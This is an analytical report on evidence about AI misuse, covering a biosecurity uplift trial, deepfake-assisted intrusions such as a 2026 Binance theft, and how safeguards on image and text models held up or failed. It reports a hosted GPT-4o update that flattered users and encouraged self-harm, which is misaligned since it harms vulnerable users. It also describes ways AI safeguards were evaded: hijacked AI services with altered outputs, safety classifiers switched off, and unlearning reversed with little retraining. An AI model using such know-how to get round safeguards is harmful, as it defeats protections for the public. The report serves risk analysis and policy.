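Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). On growing cells, the easiest of the three, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (well over a doubling).

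The trial had the same problem as the rare attack in the table. Nine people finished the core tasks, which was too few to show much, and Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The cell-growing task was more informative because more than half of the participants managed it.

Specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) had predicted that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. In the trial, AI made no visible difference to the success rate. This is the best direct evidence that the mistake about election deepfakes can be repeated in another field. In both cases, people looked at what the tool could produce and underrated everything else that success required. But this is one trial, and a wrong forecast about the average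 beginner is weaker evidence about the rare person who is unusually able or patient.

How long this result holds depends on why the models helped so little. If beginners mainly lacked the practical skill that comes from doing the work, better chatbots would change little. Participants in both groups did name YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as their most helpful resource. But researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND read the participants' chats and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Developers can reduce such errors, so the result will probably not hold for as long as it first seemed.

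Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. But the trial was easier than reality in other ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

### What the companies concluded

Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also cite a test in which an OpenAI model beat 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Considered alongside the Boston trial, that score mostly shows how much results on a written test can differ from results in a laboratory.

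The most recent published judgements are Anthropic's, which use two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic placed its Mythos 5 model between the two, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

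In November the company again judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 fell short of the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of exercises in which people, including teams of experts, had 16 hours to write a plan with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days in the case of an earlier model. Yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept misjudging which details mattered.

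In one exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have done the task in the time available without the model. The Boston trial gives a reason to discount such statements. Over its eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

Mowshowitz complains that outsiders cannot tell what score would have triggered the higher threshold, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the previous model, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on tests run by people, in which the model failed to supply expert judgement. Such a conclusion holds only until a model can supply that judgement.

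Safeguards also make the record harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks most biology research, while Mythos is for organisations that the company has vetted. A year without an attack under these restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen if an equally capable model had open weights.

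Even attempts are hard to count. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose work with its models could support biological weapons. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* recounts five cases Anthropic disclosed in which users hid their country. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who thought that scientists could have done everything in these cases without AI, but that AI put such work within reach of more people. Another scientist called the work basic research. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said nobody could tell from the disclosure whether any of it belonged to a state weapons programme. Unlike a fake nude of a classmate, a question about a virus is not evidence of abuse by itself, because it may come from a vaccine researcher.

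### From common harms to rare ones

The deepfake record justifies expecting of other kinds of misuse that if a harmful tool becomes cheap and easy to use, people will misuse it, including some who could not have done so before. How much damage they do depends on what else they need. A forecast about biological weapons should therefore cover the materials, practical skill and working laboratory an attacker needs, and which of them AI would replace.

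Forecasters cannot estimate the probability of a rare attack from the record of deepfakes. The scarcity of damaging political deepfakes is not evidence that biological misuse is unlikely, because the defences that limited the effect of the fakes, such as a sceptical press, do nothing against a pathogen. Nor does the large number of sexual deepfakes suggest that an attack is coming, since the people who make them face almost none of the obstacles that a weapon-maker does.

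This leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. For a rare catastrophe, counting incidents would provide proof only once the catastrophe had happened. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests that developers could act on partial evidence by committing beforehand to take extra precautions if tests gave certain results. Steps like growing cells would suit such a test, because enough beginners succeed at them for a change to show. About 400 participants would usually be enough to confirm a gap as large as the one in Boston.

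## Do people who misuse synthetic media go on to other AI misuse?

The number of deepfakes is a poor guide to how likely a rare attack is, but the people who make them might still be worth watching. If fraudsters and harassers tend to move on to hacking or worse, their early fakes would be a warning. People who argue this often treat three different claims as one. Escalation means that the same offender moves from synthetic media to more dangerous uses of AI. Spread means that other offenders pick up the tools, services and tricks that deepfake makers use. Combination means that an attacker uses a fake face or voice as one step in a larger attack, such as breaking into a company. There are good examples of combination and some evidence of spread, but most of the evidence people cite for escalation could not show it even if it were common.

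### Fake calls that end in a break-in

In June 2025 the Japanese cryptocurrency advocate Mai Fujimoto joined a Zoom call with an acquaintance. According to CryptoPotato's *CZ Highlights AI Deepfake Dangers as Hackers Target Trusted Link*, attackers had already broken into the acquaintance's Telegram account, so the invitation looked normal. Fujimoto saw the familiar face for about ten minutes. The sound was bad, so the caller sent a link that would supposedly fix it. The link installed malware, which let the attackers into Fujimoto's Telegram account and cryptocurrency wallet. They also took over her X account.

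OECD's *AI Deepfake Zoom Scams Target Crypto Community, Leading to Account Thefts* (2025) lists this as an AI incident. CryptoPotato's report relies on what Fujimoto said afterwards, though, and a victim can't easily tell a deepfake from a recording. Attackers who have real footage have little need for deepfakes. In October 2025, the security company Kaspersky described a North Korean campaign of fake video calls in which the other participants' faces came from real footage secretly taken from earlier victims.

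Attackers used cloned voices for the same purpose against US officials that year. The FBI warned in May 2025 that impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior officials. After chatting with a target, they sent a link that was supposedly for moving the conversation to another app but could give them access to the target's account. They could then use a real official's account to approach that official's contacts. In June somebody used AI to imitate the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable that reached the press. An official told reporters that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

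In all these cases, the attackers needed the fake only until somebody clicked a link or gave up a login. After that they relied on malware and stolen passwords. Better fakes can get more people to click, but they don't help a fraudster who doesn't know how to exploit a company's network.

### False applicants and false employers

North Korean hackers have faked both job candidates and interviewers. Jimmy Su, security chief of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, said the company received false applications every day, according to ITC.ua's *North Korean hackers are trying to get a job at Binance*. Those who reach a video interview may use voice-changing software and deepfake video. A slow connection can give them away, because they are running translation and voice software at the same time. Interviewers have also asked candidates to cover their face with a hand, which sometimes disrupts the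 deepfake.

Much of this deception doesn't require AI. Cryptonews' *CZ Warns of Advanced North Korean Hackers Posing as Job Candidates* describes an investigation into five North Korean IT workers who used more than 30 false identities, with government-issued identity cards and professional LinkedIn accounts. Other operatives registered real companies in the United States, one of them at the address of a vacant lot.

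Hackers used those companies for the opposite trick, posing as employers and sending job-seekers malware disguised as a pre-employment test. The FBI says a group known as TraderTraitor stole $308 million in bitcoin this way in 2024, after the target downloaded a malicious script, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack*.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.34 billion from Binance, probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). North Korea rejects the accusation (Khaleej Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack*, 2026). The table follows Help Net Security's account of Binance's initial report (*Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34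 billion Binance heist*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the attackers faked | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team, looking for an AI coding tool, installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned the engineer's role and colleagues' names. | The software | None by the attackers |
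| September | A "project director" contacted a different engineer through a genuine job site. After interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that hid malware. | The employer, its staff and the test | None |
| 20 October | From that engineer's computer, the attackers gained control over two more engineers, including the one from June. | Nothing reported | One of Binance's internal AI tools |
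| 29 October | The attackers logged in with stolen credentials, ran a script and used Binance's signing service to give their own software rights over a wallet. | The authorisation | None |

Press accounts of the interviews differ. Help Net Security mentions a live video screening. Dir.bg's *Фалшив AI инструмент помогнал за рекордната кражба от Binance*, a Bulgarian report, describes an interview held entirely by text and says the impostors shared a social media profile with personal photographs and videos to win the engineer's trust. Neither article says that the attackers used AI to make a face, a voice or a picture. They may not have needed to, because the company was fictitious and anyone could have played its chief executive without imitating a real person.

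People still disagree about how much AI mattered. On 2 November, the day before Binance published its report, Constantin (2026) wrote in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believed North Korean hackers used AI to research targets and trick people into giving them access. UNN's *Through a fake job interview* then reported that many people had assumed the hackers used AI to break in, but Binance's account showed mainly traditional phishing.

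In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said that the only new step in the hack was the use of Binance's own AI tool, and that none of the other steps "required a model". Segal's view is a little more credible because Cybore makes a system for spotting suspicious activity on Zoom calls, so a story about deepfaked interviewers would have been better for its business.

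Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao gives AI a bigger role. According to 聯合新聞網's *AI 成為資安雙面刃 CZ 與何一談幣安駭客事件與產業防線*, a Taiwanese report, Zhao said that hackers can now use AI to analyse stolen source code in perhaps a day instead of six months. He also said that hackers had reached Binance's staff through genuine recruiters. In The Block's *CZ calls for crypto security alliance as AI-driven attacks accelerate* (2026), Zhao expects AI to make hacking faster still. But this doesn't show that these hackers used AI to analyse stolen code. Zhao is also a shareholder, and a hack by brilliant attackers using AI is less embarrassing than one caused by careless permissions, although he has said publicly that serious security failures occurred.

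Segal and Zhao could both be right, since AI can speed up an attack that doesn't require it. To measure how much time AI saved, investigators would need to know how long the attackers spent studying the code and what tools they used.

Binance's own AI tool is more relevant to the risks of advanced AI. Yi He, the company's co-chief executive, said that Binance had encouraged staff to use AI but had given it overly broad access, according to the same Taiwanese report. The sentence UNN quotes from Binance's report does not explain what the attackers got the tool to do. In general, though, an assistant that can reach many of a company's systems is useful to whoever controls an employee's computer, and this danger would exist without deepfakes. The theft is a good example of impersonation as a step towards a huge intrusion, but so far it is not a good example of synthetic media being used for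 that step.

It was also the exception among many attempts. Binance says it stopped 57 hacking attempts linked to North Korea earlier in the year (Roberts, 2026, *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer*).

### Tools and services that offenders share

Spread does not require any one offender to become more dangerous. It only requires that somebody publishes or sells something that others can use.

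Sexual imagery is still the clearest case. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined public reports of harm from generative AI in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. Wherever they could identify the tool behind a fake nude, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. A few published models therefore served many offenders who had never met. The models helped these offenders make more sexual images, but would not help them with an unrelated crime such as breaking into a bank.

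A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 linked hacking with deepfakes, but the hacking came first. Microsoft said in early 2025 that the group had used customers' exposed login details to get into AI services, altered what the services would produce, and sold access along with instructions. Buyers used that access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

Knowledge of how to get around a provider's filters may be the most likely thing to carry over from synthetic media misuse to other AI misuse. A trick that gets a general-purpose model to produce a forbidden picture might also get it to write forbidden code. But a person who learns the trick still needs a reason to want the code and some idea of how to use it.

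### What AI companies can see

AI companies know what users ask their models to do, which journalists and the police usually don't. Bengio and colleagues list the companies' security analyses among the growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks.

Some of these reports describe one group using AI for several purposes. In November 2025 Google reported that a North Korean group, UNC1069, had used Google's Gemini model to find out where cryptocurrency wallets store their data, write messages to lure victims, and try to write code for stealing the currency. Google had also seen the group use deepfake pictures and videos of people in the cryptocurrency industry to deliver malware. This is probably the best example of one actor combining text, code, synthetic media and intrusion.

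Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used its coding agent to break into at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. It also described North Korean workers who used its models to invent work histories, pass technical interviews and then do the jobs. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that offenders were mostly adding AI to their old methods to work faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this pattern may have changed.

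The reports are collections of cases, and they don't give the share of abusive users who combine text, images, code and intrusion. The companies choose which of the cases they caught to publish, and they have an interest in appearing vigilant. Each company also sees only its own service. A criminal who cloned a voice with one provider, wrote code with another and made pictures with an open model on a laptop would look like a minor nuisance to both providers. Google could connect the deepfakes with the Gemini accounts because it also employs researchers who track hacking groups outside its own products.

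### 499 incidents

Li and colleagues combined two databases of publicly reported AI incidents, which gave them a wider view than any single company can get. They kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault and recorded who was harmed, what the harm was, what had gone wrong and what type of output the system produced. Two of the researchers coded the incidents and settled their disagreements by discussion.

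Malicious use was the most common cause, in 198 incidents, or about 40 per cent. It covers fraud, disinformation, defamation, sexual images made without consent and security threats. Problematic collection or use of data came next, with 86, followed by undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI, with 80. Together with improper use, such as submitting unchecked output in court, and disputes over whether someone had used AI at all, the problems that arose from use rather than design came to 301. An incident could have several causes, so these numbers overlap.

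Text accounted for 219 incidents, images for 93, video for 76 and audio for 49, while 62 involved systems with more than one kind of output. Malicious use was the leading cause for every type of output except text, where the most common problem was models making things up. Deepfakes accounted for most of the malicious incidents in the main categories of harm.

Li and colleagues planned to count computer code as a separate type of output, but they found only three cases and merged them with text. This count is particularly relevant to escalation, but it doesn't show that criminals hardly used AI to write code. A reporter can easily see and explain a fake video of a celebrity, whereas nobody outside a criminal group may know that a model helped to write its malware. Li and colleagues warn that people may over-report deepfakes for this sort of reason.

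The data also cannot be used to track offenders across incidents, because each entry covers a single event and the "who" in the study is the person, organisation or community harmed. If one man made a fake nude in 2023 and hacked a company in 2025, the databases would contain at most two unconnected incidents.

### Why coming first is weak evidence

Even if a researcher found that many hackers had made deepfakes first, that would not be enough to show that making deepfakes led them to hacking. Criminologists and drug researchers have argued about the same inference for decades.

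In 1975 the sociologist Denise Kandel found that young people tended to start with legal drugs, then try marijuana and only later other illegal drugs. Many people concluded that marijuana was a "gateway" to harder drugs. But some people are more inclined than others to try drugs of any kind, and marijuana is usually the first illegal drug they get a chance to try. Morral, McCaffrey and Paddock (2002), in *Reassessing the marijuana gateway effect*, used a model to show that these two facts could produce the main patterns taken as evidence for a gateway, without any gateway effect.

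The same reasoning applies to deepfakes. Suppose there are 10,000 offenders, of whom 1,000 are unusually adventurous (all the numbers here are invented). Among the adventurous, 60 per cent make deepfakes and 30 per cent hack, and doing one has no effect on doing the other. Among the other 9,000, the shares are 10 per cent and 1 per cent.

Of the 1,500 people who make deepfakes, 189 (12.6 per cent) also hack, compared with 201 (2.4 per cent) of the 8,500 who don't make them. Deepfake makers are therefore about five times as likely to be hackers, even though making deepfakes has not caused anyone to hack. Making deepfakes is also easier than hacking, so most people who do both would start with deepfakes, and their case histories would appear to show a steady escalation to worse crime.

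A gateway effect is still possible. Lynskey and colleagues (2003) compared 311 pairs of Australian twins in which only one twin had used cannabis before the age of 17. The twin who had used it early had two to five times the odds of later drug use and drug problems. Twins share a home and many or all of their genes, so background alone is less able to explain the difference, although twins still differ in friends and temperament. Deepfakes might have a gateway effect through contacts, since someone who joins a forum to swap fake nudes may meet people there who sell stolen passwords.

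State hacking groups are poor examples of escalation from synthetic media to other misuse, because they were hacking first. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, the year before the word "deepfake" appeared, and began using synthetic faces and voices later. Schoolchildren who use nudify apps, by contrast, learn very little that would help them hack.

Even a study that followed deepfake makers and similar offenders for years might miss differences in temperament. Researchers could get better evidence when a tool or forum suddenly closes for reasons unrelated to its members, as the large deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes did in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew its support. If taking part in such a site leads people to commit other crimes, its former members should afterwards commit fewer of them than members of similar sites that stayed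 open. This comparison is hard to make because most members were anonymous.

The link could be useful to the police even if it is not causal. In the invented example, 12.6 per cent of people who commit a deepfake offence also hack, compared with about 4 per cent of the whole group, so an offence might justify a closer look at the offender's other activities. But police who assumed that a deepfake offender also hacked would be wrong about seven times out of eight.

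## What did image generators show about safeguards?

Most people who misuse AI rely on models that somebody else built, so developers' decisions affect what offenders can do. In 2022, OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 but kept it on its own servers, while Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion, which had broadly similar ability. The results are probably the best real-world evidence on how safeguards affect misuse, although they are a limited guide to biological or cyber attacks, which differ from fake nudes.

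### How OpenAI protected DALL-E 2

OpenAI started by filtering violent and sexual images out of the training data. It trained classifiers (programs that sort images into categories) to find them, beginning with a few hundred examples of each kind. It then ran the classifiers over hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet and removed what they flagged. The company preferred to remove too much, because it is easy to teach a model something later and much harder to make it forget. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

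To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and violent material when asked for it. It also drew chief executives almost exclusively as men, whereas the unfiltered copy favoured men less strongly. One likely reason is that pictures on the web show women in sexual contexts more often, so the filter removed more pictures of women. Filtering made the word "woman" 14 per cent rarer in the captions and "man" 6 per cent rarer. OpenAI reduced both changes to about 1 per cent by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had made rarer.

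Because OpenAI hosted DALL·E 2, it could control who used the model as well as check prompts and pictures, and it let in new users gradually. By 18 May 2022, about a month after the launch, users had made more than 3 million images. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of the images people downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flagged images as violations, or at most about 15 in every 100,000 downloaded or shared, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible.

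That rate is low partly because the early users were a selected group and OpenAI had asked them not to share realistic faces. It also excludes any violations that the checks missed. By September the service was open to everyone, and OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that users were creating more than 2 million images a day. Even so, Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale sexual abuse of the service.

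These measures applied only to DALL-E 2. OpenAI warned in its risk document, quoted in an article that the AI Incident Database reposted, that the model's "demonstration of the potential of this technology could motivate various actors" to invest in similar systems. Stability AI needed little such motivation, since the research behind Stable Diffusion dates from 2021. The warning was still sound, because a company's safeguards on its own model give it no control over models that others build.

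### What happened to Stable Diffusion

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion in August 2022 as a file of a few gigabytes that could run on a good home computer. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two protections. The licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a safety classifier, included by default, removed unwanted pictures, though its settings could "be readily adjusted". People who ran the software on their own computers could switch the classifier off, and the company had no way of knowing.

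The training data offered little protection either. Kamachee and colleagues note that the first versions were trained on a barely filtered collection of web images with a substantial amount of pornography. In 2023 a researcher also found child sexual abuse material in the collection. Stability AI had tested the model with users before release, but did not report testing whether people could make sexual images of real individuals.

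Within months, online communities had formed to make such images and share versions of the model modified to be better at it. Others then used these versions to build nudify apps that required no technical skill to use. In September 2023, 34 providers of synthetic nudes together had more than 24 million unique visitors, though some of the providers may have used other models. By November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, modified open-weight image generators were the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

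The hosted generator and Stable Diffusion differed in their training data, their checks on prompts and pictures, their monitoring and how easily users could customise them. Comparing them therefore cannot show which difference mattered most, or that hosting prevented abuse and open weights caused it. Stable Diffusion's own history is more helpful, because Stability AI changed the training data while still releasing the weights.

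### A filtered model that users abandoned

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, after filtering adult images out of its training data. Many users disliked it. In July 2023 the company released a third generation, XL. Stability AI did not say what sexual content the XL training data contained, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people used the model that the company had included such content again.

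They compared the three generations on the main website where people share modified image models, which are called variants.

| Generation | Adult images filtered from training data | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants for each non-sexual one | Results for three explicit search terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | No | 37,075 | 0.49 | more than 179,000 |
| 2.x (from November 2022) | Yes | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
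| XL (2023) | Apparently not | 19,015 | 0.69 | more than 300,000 |

The fall from 37,075 sexual variants to 186 exaggerates the effect of filtering. The ratios of sexual to non-sexual variants imply that the first generation had about 76,000 non-sexual variants and the second only about 930, so version 2 was unpopular for non-sexual uses too. Users complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or in people's tastes may have contributed. The ratio is a fairer measure, and it fell by more than half.

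Even that may not mean people made fewer abusive images, since anyone who found version 2 useless could go back to version 1. Stability AI could not withdraw copies people had already downloaded, even if it improved later releases.

### A few models and one website

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 variants on the same website that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", a label for models of particular real people. By the end of 2024, these had been downloaded almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

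The uploads came from 2,804 accounts. One account made 975 of them, while almost half of the accounts made only one each. Banning a few prolific uploaders could therefore slow the supply.

Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, taken from the same site and from a general repository for AI models. Just over 2,000 were designed to depict a real person, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. About nine in ten were on the specialist site. That share is approximate because the two sites publish different download figures, so the researchers had to use different cut-offs for excluding rarely used variants.

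Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they can't say how many downloads led to sexual images. Only 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" variants also had the tag "sexy", and 0.2 per cent had the tag "nude". Those shares probably understate how many variants were meant for sexual images, because the site banned suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. But the download counts don't separate abusers from people who wanted to make a harmless parody. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes hosted image generators, during the research, but the counts come from public data that others can check.

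The site's rules covered the example pictures that advertised a variant, but did not clearly forbid making a model of somebody without consent. An uploader could illustrate a variant with respectable portraits, and whoever downloaded it could then use it to make objectionable images.

Kamachee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in video. They counted search results for the ten most popular open-weight families of video generators on six Reddit forums, on the specialist site and on an archive of its deleted models. Two families accounted for about 86 per cent of the results on three forums for sexual AI content, compared with about 40 per cent on three general forums. On the specialist site, one family produced 94 per cent of the sexual videos but also 91 per cent of the non-sexual ones, so its share of the sexual videos mostly reflected its overall popularity there.

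These figures are also indirect. Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for sexual content of every kind and assumed that the same models are used to make non-consensual imagery, because searching for the abusive material itself would have been unethical and possibly illegal. They covered only English-language sites, and all ten model families were open-weight, so the shares don't show how open models compare with hosted ones. In a separate check, they found a lower proportion of sexual content for xAI's hosted Grok, but weeks later people used it to make sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. Hosting therefore helps only if the provider uses the control it has.

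Developers rarely explained what they had done to prevent abuse. None of the ten reported testing whether people could easily teach its model to make sexual content after release, and when Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten, one replied. The developer of the model family most used for sexual content had said in one sentence that it filtered its training data. Either the filter was weak or users quickly taught the model what the filter had removed.

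Pressure on one website can make a difference when so much of the supply passes through it. In May 2025 the site banned models of real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then moved more than 5,000 of the banned models, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, to the general repository. Despite repeated requests, the repository took nearly five months to remove some of them. The ban probably made such models harder to find, but it could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

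### OpenAI's earlier experiment with GPT-2

Three years before DALL-E 2, OpenAI had tried a compromise between hosting a model and publishing it. In February 2019, it published a small version of its text model GPT-2 and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word from 8 million web pages. It could write a convincing paragraph, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, such as misleading news articles, online impersonation, and automated spam and abuse.

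Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic specialists' reaction to GPT-2 as largely negative. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The digital-rights group EFF criticised the company for hinting at dangers without presenting the evidence. Withholding the model did not keep the method secret. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that several people reproduced the work in whole or in part. One was Connor Leahy, the future head of Conjecture, who announced that he would publish his copy but later decided against it.

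OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the releases were spaced out to allow time to study the risks and benefits. When the full model came out, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. However, outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

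Critics can reasonably cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, but the good outcome may have been due more to the model's weakness than to anything about text models in general. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output improved. Demand mattered too, since many people already wanted fake nudes when Stable Diffusion appeared, while few criminals needed an unreliable text generator.

The staged release gave OpenAI several chances to stop before it published the strongest version. But it would have helped little if the first version had been dangerous, because each stage was irreversible.

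### What carries over to more dangerous models

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the problem of recall with two text models from OpenAI. After an update to the hosted GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The same problem applies to any kind of ability, because users have their own copies and those who want a flaw can keep the old version after the developer publishes a repaired one.

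Terms of use are weak for both text and image models once the weights are published, because the developer can't see who breaks the terms. A hosted provider can enforce its terms and run checks that users can't remove. In April 2026 OpenAI described image software in which classifiers examine a request before it reaches the generator, and a separate model then checks the inputs and outputs. An open-weight developer can publish the same checks, but anyone planning misuse will leave them out.

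Safeguards inside the model are harder to remove, though some are still fragile. "Unlearning" is further training meant to make a finished model lose an ability. The update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which people reversed it with fewer than 100 training examples. The effects of filtering the data before training tend to last longer, because anyone who wants the missing ability has to teach it to the model from scratch.

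### Filtering text

Experiments with text models support this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had prepared the training data carefully. It reports that these models still resisted malicious retraining after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about biological threats.

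Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen this resistance, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical texts. Ordinary training adjusts a model to predict text better, but during the rest of the training they also occasionally adjusted the model to predict medicine worse. Matching an unfiltered model on medical papers then required more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The model had only a billion parameters, however, and the result may not hold for the largest ones.

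How well filtering training data works depends heavily on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, while filtering out narrow topics or simple tendencies, such as rudeness, does not. One attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, and developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why.

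Images are also easier to judge than text. A classifier can usually tell whether an image is sexual, but the knowledge behind a biological weapon overlaps with ordinary medicine. The overlap is greater in computer security, where defenders and attackers both need to know how to find flaws. Because a harmless-looking article may contain one dangerous paragraph, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Text models may still work out a missing fact from related ones, or look it up online if connected to a search tool.

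The evidence is thinner for models that work with proteins or DNA. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of its training data. Other researchers later improved some of the model's risky abilities by training it on those genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knew how well the model would have performed without the filter, so nobody could tell how much protection the filter had provided.

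### When one group is enough

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are still useful once an unprotected model is available, which some people dispute. They say that small obstacles still deter many people, and that many who make fake nudes are teenagers with little skill. They compare this with film and music piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though determined users could still find the copies.

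This argument is much weaker for rare catastrophes, because obstacles mostly stop people who would have failed anyway. In an invented example, 100 groups want to carry out an attack. Ninety-five are unskilled and each have a one in 100,000 chance of success, while five are skilled and each have a one in 100 chance. A safeguard that stops all the unskilled groups and none of the skilled ones removes 95 per cent of the attackers but less than 2 per cent of the risk. With fake nudes, nearly everyone who has the tool succeeds, so stopping 95 per cent of users would prevent most of the harm.

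Obstacles could still slow down a skilled group. Retraining a filtered model takes data, computing power and time, which gives the police longer to notice. Frontier text models are also much harder to run than image generators, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that misuse of the largest ones will be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But those actors matter most here. If one of them removes a model's protections and publishes the result, as people did with image models, everyone else can use it without repeating the work.

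Developers therefore need to consider who might use a model before they release it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a way to do this. It describes the need as urgent because in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best hosted models on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. The result shows that open models can come close to hosted ones in this field, although, as the Boston trial suggests, it does not show that the model could help somebody in a laboratory.

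### The case for open release

Stability AI defended its approach before the US Congress. Its *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023) compares image models to paintbrushes, typewriters and Photoshop, and says that the user determines what they produce. That is true, but image models let a schoolchild make a realistic nude of a classmate in minutes, which a paintbrush does not. The comparison leaves out the marginal risk, which was large for intimate imagery.

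Other arguments for openness are stronger. Researchers who study how a model works internally often need its weights, and outsiders can test an open model without the company's permission. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone, and people who speak a language that large companies neglect can adapt one to it. Security teams can use open models to find flaws in their own systems. Open weights also prevent a few companies from deciding alone who may use AI and for what. Despite their findings, Kamachee and colleagues do not want to prohibit powerful open models.

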